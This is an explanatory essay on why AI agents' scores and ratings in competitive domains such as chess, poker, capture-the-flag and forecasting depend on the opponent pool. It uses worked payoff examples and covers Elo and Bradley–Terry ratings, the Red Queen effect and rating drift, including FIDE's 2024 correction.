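# Measuring AI capability in competitive domains where the opponents keep changing

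## How a score can change while the agent stays the same

In competitive domains such as chess, poker, stock trading and computer security, each participant's result depends on what the others do. An AI agent here is any program that chooses actions towards a goal, from a chess engine to a language model with a trading account. An agent's capability is harder to measure in these domains than elsewhere because its opponents change as people write better programs, firms buy the same tools as their rivals, and new models replace old ones. An agent's results can therefore get worse while the agent improves, or better while it stays the same.

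Most published measurements of AI use a fixed test. An evaluator might write 500 mathematics problems, run the agent on them and report the percentage solved. Because the problems stay the same, then apart from luck and leaked answers, a change in the percentage means the agent has changed. In a contest, the evaluator scores the agent by the points it earns against other agents. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, call these two set-ups "agent vs task" and "agent vs agent", and note that in a contest the task is to beat another agent.

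Leading models now score close to the maximum on many fixed tests, so those tests no longer separate them. Contests have a large advantage here because the opposition gets stronger as the models do. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as part of the reason for building a platform where language models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf against each other. But a change in the opponents also changes what the evaluator is measuring, because opponents "form part of each player's environment" (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*).

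### Zero-sum games, payoff matrices and pools

A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other side loses. A two-player poker hand is zero-sum because every chip one player wins comes from the other. In chess, a win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, so the two players' scores always add up to one. Subtracting half a point from each score makes them add up to zero. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) makes the same adjustment by subtracting one half from each player's win probability.

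A payoff matrix is a table giving each agent's expected result against every other. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) uses win probabilities as the entries. If P(i, j) is the probability that agent i beats agent j, then P(i, j) = 1 − P(j, i), so half the table determines the rest. Evaluators estimate these probabilities from games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played 40 chess games per pair of models, which leaves a typical error from luck of up to about 8 percentage points in each entry. They played 20,000 hands per pair in poker, which involves far more luck.

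The pool is the set of opponents an evaluator tests an agent against, together with the share of games the agent plays against each. The agent's score is the share of points it is expected to win against a given pool. It equals the sum of the entries in the agent's row of the payoff matrix, each multiplied by that opponent's share of the games. The score depends on both the agent and the pool, so a score quoted without its pool is incomplete.

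### A worked example

Take three strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. R beats S, S beats P, and P beats R, each 90% of the time. A fourth strategy, G, is a solid all-rounder that beats each of the other three 55% of the time. Any strategy playing against itself scores 50%. The payoff matrix shows the expected score of the strategy in each row against the strategy in each column:

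| | R | P | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 50% | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| **P** | 90% | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| **S** | 10% | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| **G** | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |

Suppose an evaluator tests R against a pool of 80% S, 10% P and 10% R. The score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 78%. A year later most of the S players have switched to P, and the pool is now 80% P, 10% S and 10% R. The same R, with not one line of code altered, scores 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 22%. The other strategies move as well:

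| | Against the pool of mostly S | Against the pool of mostly P |
|---|---|---|
| **R** | 78% | 22% |
| **P** | 22% | 50% |
| **S** | 50% | 78% |
| **G** | 55% | 55% |

R drops from first place to last. Someone who saw only R's two scores would wrongly conclude that R had got much worse, and someone who saw only S's would wrongly conclude that S had made a breakthrough.

For any pool made up of R, P and S, R's score is 50% plus 40% times the difference between the share of S and the share of P, so it varies only with the mix of opponents. G scores 55% against every such pool, but even this score isn't quite a stable property of G. If other players notice how well G does and adopt it, G meets more copies of itself and its score falls towards 50%.

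Real payoff matrices are messier but have the same features. In the poker part of Game Arena, ten language models, all available by February 2026, each played every other model at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, losing about 95 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini and finished third in chips, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its total to large margins in favourable pairings. If the organisers had left GPT-5 mini out, Grok 4's average winnings would almost certainly have been lower, without any change to Grok 4.

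### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or pool. The best response to R is P, which wins 90% of the time. The best response is R against the pool of mostly S, and S against the pool of mostly P. If the pool holds equal shares of R, P and S, each of those three scores exactly 50%, and the best response is G, which scores 55%.

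A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In the example, the only equilibrium is for both players to use G. Each then scores 50%, and a player who alone switches to R, P or S drops to 45%. Both players using R is not an equilibrium, because either one could switch to P and win 90% of the time.

No mixture of strategies can be an equilibrium strategy. In a game with the same rules for both sides, each player can score 50% by copying the other's strategy. The two scores add up to 100%, so at an equilibrium both must equal 50%, and neither player can have a reply that scores more. An equilibrium strategy therefore never scores below 50% against any opponent. A player who uses R, P or S in a fraction q of games and G in the rest scores 50% minus 5% times q against a pure G player, which is below 50% unless q is zero. This rules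 out every strategy except G, including the even mix of R, P and S, which would be the equilibrium if G did not exist.

Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) state the general rule that the Nash equilibria of a symmetric zero-sum game are the agents, or mixtures of agents, that beat or tie all the others. They add that, loosely, this replaces the idea of a best agent in games that have none. GPT-5.2 was the equilibrium agent in the poker matches, where it beat each of the other nine models between 57% and 76% of the time. That result covers only those ten models. An eleventh might beat GPT-5.2, and an evaluator can search for such an opponent. The amount that opponent wins beyond the value of the game is the agent's exploitability.

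G is the equilibrium strategy, but it doesn't always score highest. Against the pool of mostly S, G earns 55% and R earns 78%. G is the safe choice for a player who doesn't know which opponents it will face, but R scores higher if the player knows that most of them play S.

### Elo ratings

Evaluators often boil the payoff matrix down to one number per player. The most common such number is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, the share of points A should expect to win against B is

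E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

If A's rating is 35 points higher, the exponent is −35/400, or −0.0875. Ten to that power is about 0.82, and 1/1.82 is about 0.55, so A's expected score is 55%. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%. The lookup table in the rating regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), also gives 0.55 for any gap from 33 to 39 points.

The formula uses only the gap between the two ratings, so adding 200 points to every player on the list would leave all the predictions the same. A rating by itself therefore doesn't measure absolute strength. FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one", and Game Arena set its lowest-rated chess model to zero.

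Ratings also inherit the dependence on the pool. Say that R, P and S all start with the same rating, and a rating office then estimates R's strength from its games against the pool of mostly S. By FIDE's table, a 78% score corresponds to 220 points above the opposition. Against the pool of mostly P, R's 22% corresponds to 220 points below. The same program comes out 440 points apart. (A slower version of this problem, in which the numbers on a list gradually change meaning as players come and go, is rating drift.)

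Playing everyone equally often does not fully fix this. If R, P, S and G each play the same number of games against one another, the fitted ratings put G 35 points above the other three, who tie. The formula then predicts G's results exactly, but it gives R a 50% chance of beating S when the true figure is 90%. Balduzzi and colleagues made this point in 2018 with ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where all three strategies get the same rating, so the ratings can't be used to predict who wins any pairing.

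### The Red Queen

Scores can also mislead by staying flat while everyone improves. If all the players in a pool get stronger but the gaps between them stay the same, their win rates and Elo ratings don't change.

This is the Red Queen effect, named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the character for a 1973 paper, "A New Evolutionary Law". According to the University of Oslo, which keeps an archive of Van Valen's work, the paper made two proposals. The first, the Law of Constant Extinction, was that, judging by fossils, a group's chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has existed. This is odd if evolution makes species better adapted over time, because older groups should then be safer. The second, the Red Queen's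 hypothesis, was Van Valen's explanation. A species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which also adapt. When one species improves, its competitors, predators or prey lose out and evolve in turn, so constant change brings no lasting safety.

Biologists dispute both proposals. Nautilus reports that researchers at the University of Zurich, working from 20,000 fossils covering 145 million years, rejected the constant-extinction law for sharks and rays. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) used a simple three-species evolutionary game and found that all sides adapt continuously in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. Evaluators don't need to settle this dispute. They need only the weaker point that relative results can hide shared progress, which follows from arithmetic in a zero-sum game.

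In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) deliberately reproduced the effect in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share one simulated memory and try to crash each other. A language model repeatedly rewrote the programs, and a simulator kept the ones that fought best. Programs that evolved against a single opponent were narrow. Together they beat or tied 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28%. The researchers then ran many rounds in which each new program had to beat all of its predecessors, and the programs gradually became better all-round fighters. The researchers measured this progress in matches against human-written programs that had played no part in the training. Results within the lineage would be a poor measure, because each new program faced more predecessors than the last.

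### The domains

Real domains differ in how closely they resemble the four-strategy game. Chess is the cleanest case, with two players, no hidden information, a definite result and a long history of Elo ratings. Go is similar, though Balduzzi and colleagues point to three Go programs that beat one another in a cycle. Poker adds hidden cards and a lot of luck. StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, also hides information, and cycles often arise in such games.

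Yang and colleagues took 12 games from an annual competition at Tsinghua University in which people submit programs that play for them. They had AI agents write programs to face 1,920 archived human entries. Because the archive never changes, this contest is closer to a fixed test. The strongest set-up, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, finished first in six of the games. In security contests, by contrast, attackers compete against defenders, and each repair a defender makes changes the problem the attackers face.

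Financial markets fit the model least well. Everyone can profit at once when a market rises, so a trader's raw return mixes the market's movement with alpha, the part of the return that exposure to the market and other known factors does not explain. In simulated trading by six language models, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found no significant alpha in any of 91 runs. Evaluators also cannot bring back last year's traders to compete against this year's agent.

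## Choosing the question and the opponents that answer it

An evaluator should decide what they want to know about an agent before choosing its opponents. In a competitive domain, they could ask at least five different questions, and the same agent can look excellent on one and very weak on another.

| Question | Who needs the answer | Opponents it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the agent against today's field? | Someone about to enter it in a contest or put it to work | Current competitors, in their current proportions |
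| How strong is it against a fixed past field? | Developers and governments tracking progress over years | A frozen pool |
| How badly does it do against the worst opponent for it? | Anyone whose rivals can study the agent, such as a bank or a network defender | A best response, or the closest thing a search can find |
| How fast does it adapt? | Someone who will leave it running while the field changes | A pool that changes during the test |
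| What does it earn at a given adoption rate? | A firm deciding whether to buy it, or a regulator expecting wide use | A pool in which a set share of players have the same technology |

In the worked example, R's score falls from 78% to 22% when measured against each year's own field, and stays at 78% against a frozen copy of the first year's pool. The constant score correctly shows that R itself hasn't changed, but someone about to enter R in a tournament needs to know about the 22%.

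Against whichever of the other strategies is worst for it, R scores 10% and G scores 55%.

Another agent looks at the pool and picks whichever strategy does best against it, so it plays R in the first year and S in the second. If it switches immediately, it scores 78% in both years. If it needs 20 games out of 100 to notice that the pool has changed, it scores 22% in those games and 78% in the rest, for an average of about 67%. It also has the same weakness as R, because an opponent that changes strategy just after it does can hold it to 10%.

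For the adoption question, suppose the pool starts with equal shares of R, P and S, and a fraction a of players then switch to G. G scores (55 − 5a)%, and the players who keep their old strategies score (50 − 5a)%. At 40% adoption, G scores 53% and the others score 48%. G's score falls as adoption rises, but a player always scores 5 points more with G than without it. A firm that looked only at the falling score might wrongly decide that G was no longer worth buying.

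### Where the opponents come from

Frozen programs are the cheapest opponents to run once an evaluator has collected them, and they never change, so they suit the question about a past field. Yang and colleagues used an archive of this kind, with 1,920 human entries. One weakness is that agents can learn the programs' strategies. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The researchers had three language models write complete strategy programs for 20 card games, then had models play against the programs with and without a description of the program's strategy. The description improved the models' results by 0.72 chips per game on the same deals. On five games the researchers could calculate the best possible reply to each program, so they scored play from 0 (the worst reply) to 1 (the best). With the description, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 and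 Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01, where values above 1 are sampling error. An agent whose training data included the archived programs could get a similar boost, which the evaluator would mistake for skill. Frozen programs also stop being a challenge once good agents beat all of them.

Engines at fixed settings avoid some of this, because an evaluator can raise their strength. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, tested small chess-playing language models against Stockfish 16.1, a chess engine far stronger than any human, at its skill levels 0 to 5. Stockfish could examine up to 100,000 positions per move with no time limit, so that a faster computer would not make it a stronger opponent. Each model played only 600 games, 100 per level, and the researchers calculated its rating from the levels' published ratings. But all six opponents are the same program.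 At low levels Stockfish plays worse by adding random errors to its scores for the best moves, which probably doesn't produce the mistakes a weak human makes. A good result against level 3 therefore doesn't guarantee a good result against people with the same rating. Most domains outside board games have no such engine.

Held-out players are opponents that nobody used while building or tuning the agent, such as the human-written Core War programs that Kumar and colleagues kept for their final tests. Human opponents are expensive, and the samples are small. Metaculus, a forecasting website, pays ten professional forecasters to answer some of the questions in its tournaments for AI bots, and hides their forecasts so that bots can't copy them. In spring 2026 it picked the ten best bots using questions that the professionals had not answered, then compared the bot team with the professional team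 on 99 questions that both had answered. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the teams was about 7 points wide and included zero. Players are no longer held out once a developer looks at the results against them and keeps the version of the agent that did best.

Live ladders, which are contests that anyone can enter, come closest to today's field. *CTFusion* (2026) entered AI agents in five live capture-the-flag events, security contests in which teams break into deliberately flawed systems to find hidden strings of text called flags. GPT-4.1, running in an agent program called EnIGMA, placed 163rd of 1,059 teams at CubeCTF in early July 2025 and 335th of 985 at UIUCTF three weeks later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a different agent program, fell from 90th to 535th. The agents were the same at both events, but the puzzles and the field were different, and an evaluator can't rerun either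 event to find out which mattered more.

An agent can also fall on a ladder while its underlying technology improves. Metaculus enters its own bots in its tournaments and has kept their prompt nearly the same since 2024, changing mainly the language model. The best of them placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and 10th in autumn 2025. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, although they ran on newer models. The most likely reason is that the other entrants improved faster.

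The remaining source of opponents is other current models, as in Game Arena. They are easy to arrange and keep up to date, but evaluators have to run many games. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) note that about five repeats are enough to get steady results on a question-and-answer test. Their games took about 150 repeats per pairing before adding more stopped revealing further differences between models. Many game benchmarks run too few games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that some report results from only a few thousand interactions in games where luck plays a large part. The number of pairings also grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so evaluators skip some. In Shadarevian's tournament of twelve models, 47 of the 66 possible pairs met, and the three newest models had the least certain results because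 each had played only three to five others.

### A pool made of the models themselves

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) is a benchmark in which models play only against other models, in a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play each game under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make a speech to the group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy ran 999 games among 49 models.

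Each model gets a skill number, and its chance of winning a game is its number divided by the sum of all seven players' numbers. GPT-5.5 came first with 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while a player no better than the rest would win one in seven. Its predicted chance of winning is 48% against six opponents with a skill of 1, and 23% against six opponents as strong as GPT-5.2. The skill number is supposed to stay the same in both cases, so it should let an evaluator compare models that faced different opponents.

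This matters because the pool changed while Murphy was running it. Some models left because they kept losing, cost too much or had unreliable providers. Later entrants therefore faced stronger opponents, and the formula gives them extra credit for beating those opponents. But the formula assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing, and Murphy's data suggest that it does. Eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider. The effect was largest for OpenAI's finalists, at 15.7 points, and too small to distinguish from chance for Anthropic's. The names are anonymous, so the voters were presumably responding to how the finalists wrote or played.

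Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, including the top four. Some of their lead may come from having other OpenAI models among the voters. A pool with fewer OpenAI models might give a closer ranking, though it's hard to guess how much closer. Votes from other OpenAI models can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both would benefit from them.

Murphy says the game resists saturation (the point where a test is too easy to tell the best agents apart) because a new model can always beat the current leader. The exception, according to Murphy, is that if models stop getting better at the game, the leading ones will just trade wins.

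### Whether zero-sum games run out

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call games "evergreen" benchmarks. Mammadli and colleagues disagree, at least about two-player zero-sum games. They argue that two equilibrium players tie on average, as two G players do in the worked example, so once every model plays near equilibrium, every entry in the payoff matrix is close to 50% and the scores can't separate the models. They suggest using general-sum games instead, where one side's gain needn't be the other's loss and different equilibria can have very different payoffs.

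Their results fit the argument only loosely. They had ten open-weight models play five games. In Colonel Blotto, a zero-sum game in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields, all ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and extra output lowers the price for both, scores ranged from 7.8 to 48.9.

However, flat scores don't prove equilibrium play. R, P and S also tie against an equal mix of the three, despite their lopsided cycle. A result from Mammadli and colleagues makes hidden cycles of this size unlikely. Their selector was told which model it was facing and could choose the most suitable opponent, weighing cost as well as points, but it scored only 50.6 in Colonel Blotto. The ten models may still share the same bad habits, in which case they would tie with each other and all lose to an outsider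 who noticed those habits.

*GENSTRAT* is a better test because it includes games with known solutions. It used a program to generate new two-player zero-sum card games with betting, and tested twelve models on 50 of them in over 40,000 matches. It solved 27 of the games exactly and had ten of the models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models roughly broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose a move as good as any available in 99.1% of its decisions. So on these games the strongest models have already reached the point that Mammadli and colleagues warn about.

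The differences between models reappeared on harder games. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game across all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest, 1.7 times as large. Part of the increase comes from higher stakes, and Shadarevian and colleagues put the ratio at 1.35 after adjusting for them. They chose the eight games using a difficulty score fitted to the models' results, which could exaggerate the gap. But when they instead chose eight games by how much a good move depends on later events in the deal, a measure that uses no model results, the gap was still 5.2.

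A particular zero-sum game can therefore stop separating models, and the evaluator can replace it with a harder one. But the harder games mostly widen the gap between strong and weak models. The top six still overlapped on the hardest games, and the researchers decline to rank them there. The hardest games are also too big to solve exactly, so an evaluator can rank models on them only by having the models play each other, and the ranking then depends on which models are in the pool.

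In general-sum games, a spread in scores may reflect style more than skill. In the game of Chicken, two players choose whether to dare or to swerve, and both do badly if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model, dared in 96% of rounds and scored 69.6. The smaller and larger versions of the same model never dared, and scored 87.5 and 87.3. In a pool with more opponents that swerve, daring would score better relative to swerving, and the ranking might reverse. A deployer can still learn something useful about a model's behavior from such games, but they are a poor way to measure which model plays better.

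### What a rank among human contestants means

Developers often describe an agent by where it would rank among people. These comparisons need care even when the people compete without AI. *ALE-Bench* (2025) placed OpenAI's o4-mini-high in the top 11.8% of human contestants in a series of optimisation contests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. The paper warns that this rating probably overstates the model's ability, because the model's results were very uneven and the site's formula rewards high scores without penalising low ones.

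The larger problem begins when contestants start using AI themselves. Suppose an agent beats 95% of unaided contestants. Then 30% of the contestants, spread evenly across the ability range, adopt an AI tool that lets them beat it. The agent now beats 95% of the remaining 70%, or 66.5% of the field. It has dropped from the top 5% to about the top third, although neither the agent nor the contestants' own skill has changed. Its rank still shows where it placed in the contest, but no longer measures how it compares with a person working alone.

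Capture-the-flag contests have gone furthest down this road. In March 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in picoCTF, a student contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs. Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and finished 297th of 10,460 teams. At that time a place in the top 3% still said something about how Claude compared with students. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, a report from Carnegie Mellon on six years of the contest, show what happened next:

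| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

The 2022 contest had a different set of challenges, so its points gap isn't comparable. In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so finishing time alone determined their ranking. The typical hard challenge was first solved within five minutes, compared with 40 minutes or more in every earlier year. An agent that matched the best teams' score could have finished anywhere from 1st to 50th, depending on its speed.

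Carnegie Mellon doesn't record which tools contestants use, so the role of AI is an inference. Kearns and colleagues consider three other explanations: easier challenges, leaked answers and stronger entrants. They reject the first because they kept the difficulty stable, and the second because leaks usually produce a late burst of solutions among weaker teams, whereas these solutions came as soon as the contest opened. Their case against stronger entrants is weaker. They point out that newcomers did much better while returning players' relative results got worse, with 84% of returning players improving their percentile before AI tools were common and 41% afterwards. But a percentile depends on how other entrants perform, so that fall could be the Red Queen effect. Even so, I think AI use is by far the most likely explanation for such a sudden change.

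The best contestants seem to have adopted AI first. In a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, AI agents made up 2.7% of registered accounts (Woollacott, 2026, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*). Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams included agents. Evaluators usually look for "expert human level" at the top of the table, which is where AI was most common. The strongest human team still beat the strongest AI team, by 36 challenges to 32.

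Smaller events can give a cleaner comparison. At a Florida State University contest on 15 November 2025, a team using the AI system in *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) won with 215 points, against 205 and 200 for the next two teams. The other teams were human, though some may well have used a chatbot. The contest was also a single four-hour event, and a ranking can depend heavily on when it is taken. The agent in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) played for three hours in a contest with 8,129 teams. It ranked 22nd when it stopped and 859th when the contest ended.

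Debono (2026) blames the scoring in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, a post from OtterSec, a security company that sponsors these contests. In the usual format a team either solves a challenge or doesn't, so there is a maximum score, and once AI gets teams close to it, the ranking mostly measures luck and how much computing each team can pay for. Debono prefers formats in which teams compete directly, such as a shooting game in which teams had to work out how the software communicated and then write bots to beat each other's. This spreads the scores out again, but they are relative to a changing field and no better as a measure of human ability.

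Some programming contests still provide a human baseline because they supervise contestants in person. Codeforces is the best-known open site, and *FAIR* (2025) notes that researchers use its rating tiers as a scale for language models. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes Codeforces as unsupervised, with no enforced limit on AI. Yao followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. The data don't show AI use directly, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt, and found that newer users' practice had shifted in that direction. A model's 2025 Codeforces percentile therefore compares it with people, an unknown number of whom had AI help. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest ban AI and supervise their finals, so their results still describe unaided people.

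Even then, the model and its opponents have to compete under matching conditions. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with IOI contestants on three tasks, and the model had the advantage on one. But the model had a single attempt at medium reasoning effort, while the contestants had five hours and up to fifty submissions per task, so the comparison probably understates what the model can do.

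Forecasting has no fixed test that everyone can sit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that "85% of questions right" means little without knowing how hard the questions were, so forecasters have to be measured against each other, and the result depends heavily on which people are included. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's bots finished 37th. That put it in the top 7% of all 551 entrants, but 37th of the 51 who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. In spring 2026 another of its bots came 33rd, out of 1,130 entrants or out of 54 regular ones. The bots look exceptional against all entrants but slightly below average against regular ones, and most of the difference comes from entrants who answered few questions.

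Bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, Metaculus scored its bot team at −20.03 against the professional team in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable on that benchmark from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

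These comparisons depend on the humans doing their own forecasting, which will be harder to ensure in open tournaments. The Astral Codex Ten post describes buying an AI forecast for $8 in five minutes. An entrant in an open cup can do the same, and the organisers would have trouble detecting it.

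## Keeping ratings comparable over time

An agent's rank and rating among human contestants both change when the contestants change. Suppose a program was rated 1700 in 2023 and 1800 in 2026. This shows improvement only if a rating of 1700 represented the same strength in both years. Rating scales often shift over time, and the shifts on chess lists have reached hundreds of points.

### How results become ratings

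Chess federations mostly adjust ratings as results come in. The Elo update is

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where S is the player's score in the game, E is the score that the Elo formula predicted, and K sets how far one result can move the rating. If a 1500 player beats a 1600 player and K is 20, the formula predicted 0.36, so the winner gains 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points. The loser, if K is also 20, drops by 12.8. The update only passes points from one player to the other.

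Evaluators of computer programs usually fit all the ratings at once instead, with the Bradley–Terry model. Each player i has a strength γ_i, and the chance that i beats j is γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). The evaluator looks for the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. One common procedure starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

γ_i = W_i / Σ_j [ n_ij / (γ_i + γ_j) ]

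where W_i is the number of points i has won and n_ij is the number of games between i and j. The numbers soon settle. A rating is then 400 × log10(γ), which gives the same curve as the Elo formula. If A scores 60 out of 100 against B, A's strength is 1.5 times B's, a gap of 70 points.

The Elo update gives recent games more weight, so it can follow a player whose strength is changing, but its ratings keep fluctuating even if the player stays the same. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) notes that the Bradley–Terry score converges to the true strength, where one exists, while the online Elo score doesn't. The Bradley–Terry fit is therefore the better choice for frozen programs.

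With either method, someone has to choose the zero point of the scale, because only the gaps between ratings affect the predictions. If two groups of players never meet, each group needs its own zero, and the results provide no way to compare ratings between the groups.

### How the scale slides

Suppose a club has nine players whose ratings average 1500. A newcomer enters at 1500, turns out to be weak, loses 100 points to the nine and retires. The average rating of the nine has risen by about 11, although none of them plays any better. After ten such newcomers, the average is about 1611.

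The opposite happens if newcomers enter rated too low. A newcomer who enters 100 points below their true strength and then wins those points back lowers the nine players' average by 11 points. Drift therefore depends on who enters, who leaves, and what rating the organisers give newcomers.

Differences in K can also add points to the rating pool. FIDE uses a K of 40 for new junior players, while many established players have 20. If a junior scores a tenth of a point more than expected against an adult with a K of 20, the junior gains 4 points and the adult loses 2, so the game creates 2 points. This partly makes up for juniors improving faster than their ratings. But when two improving juniors play each other, one gains what the other loses, so their combined rating stays the same even though both have improved. This is another case of the Red Queen effect. Chess Scotland deals with it by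 letting both players gain points when two equally rated juniors draw.

Draws cause a different kind of drift by shrinking the scale. If two strong engines play from a set of opening positions, and half of the positions lead to a draw whatever the stronger engine does, that engine can't score more than 75%, so its rating lead can't exceed 191 points. If 90% of the positions are certain draws, the limit is 35 points. The top engines' ratings bunch together as their play approaches perfection, even if one of them would find wins that the others miss in harder positions.

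Testers can get around this by starting games from lopsided openings, or by treating two games with the colours reversed as a single result. *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, describes a rating called WILO, in which engines replay drawn games until one of them wins. WILO removes the limit, but its numbers don't match Elo ratings.

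### FIDE's correction of 2024

The best-documented case of drift is FIDE's rating list. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) compared five years of games with the predictions of the Elo table. Players with a 200-point advantage were predicted to score 76% but scored 68%, which corresponds to a real advantage of about 130 points. Players rated around 1000 were predicted to score 8% against players rated around 1400 but scored 19%. Sonas found that between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were only about 60% of the differences on the list.

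Sonas mainly blames the ratings that FIDE gave to newcomers. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of new players entered with ratings between 1600 and 1899. Those who entered very low tended to gain points afterwards and those who entered very high tended to lose them, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Later, newcomers most often entered with ratings between 1000 and 1199, and players who entered in that range gained points from everyone else the fastest. Over the years, the loss spread to higher-rated players. FIDE had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or above every January from 2010, while the number of lower-rated players grew enormously. Sonas doubts that almost none of the newcomers became masters, and the more natural explanation is that the masters' ratings were falling.

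Any rating list would show some of this shortfall, because players with high ratings have, on average, had some luck. John Kominek, a computer-chess hobbyist, suggests that it also arises because people sometimes agree quick draws with weaker opponents. But neither cause explains why the shortfall kept growing for over a decade. Masters also presumably have the most reason to agree quick draws, yet games between them fitted the table better than games at lower levels.

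The correction took effect on 1 March 2024, according to FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024). Each player rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase of 0.4 × (2000 − rating) points, so a rating of 1000 became 1400 and a rating of 1500 became 1700. About 350,000 players gained points, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400, and it now adds two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents when calculating a newcomer's first rating, which pulls extreme entry ratings towards the middle.

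In Sonas's simulation, the change removed about two-thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. Most of the remaining gap was there because FIDE didn't adjust ratings above 2000. vladchess (2024), in *FIDE rating changes*, examined the first seven months of results and warned against reading long-term trends into them.

The correction improves the list but makes older ratings harder to compare with newer ones. If a language model played at the level of a 1500-rated person in 2023, the same play would put it at about 1700 in April 2024, so a claim that a program "plays at 1700 level" needs a date.

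### Chess-engine lists

Testers of chess engines have adjusted their rating scales even more often, usually to stay in line with human ratings. Kominek, replying to De Billoëz (2026) in *Real engine ELO*, quotes the record of the Swedish list SSDF, which lowered all its ratings several times between 1985 and 1989 and by another 100 points in 2000. The cuts total about 280 points.

The volunteer list CCRL started from a better-defined base. According to the thread *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*, its testers took 14 engines that were also on the SSDF list in November 2006 and matched their average rating to the SSDF average. They later cut every rating by 100 points because, according to a tester named Banks, the ratings were far above those on other lists. Another list, CEGT, cut its ratings by 200 points at around the same time. The two lists had been about 50 points apart, and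 a poster in the thread complained that they were now 150 apart.

In January 2024 CCRL changed its statistical method instead of its zero point. Its rating program had used a preset value for how common draws are, and the testers now had it estimate that value from the games. Many engines below 2400 lost 100 points or more, and some at the top gained. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, had expected a new engine to rate 2170 and now expected 2050, although the engine and the games were the same. Six weeks later, FIDE compressed its scale for human players, whereas CCRL had stretched its own.

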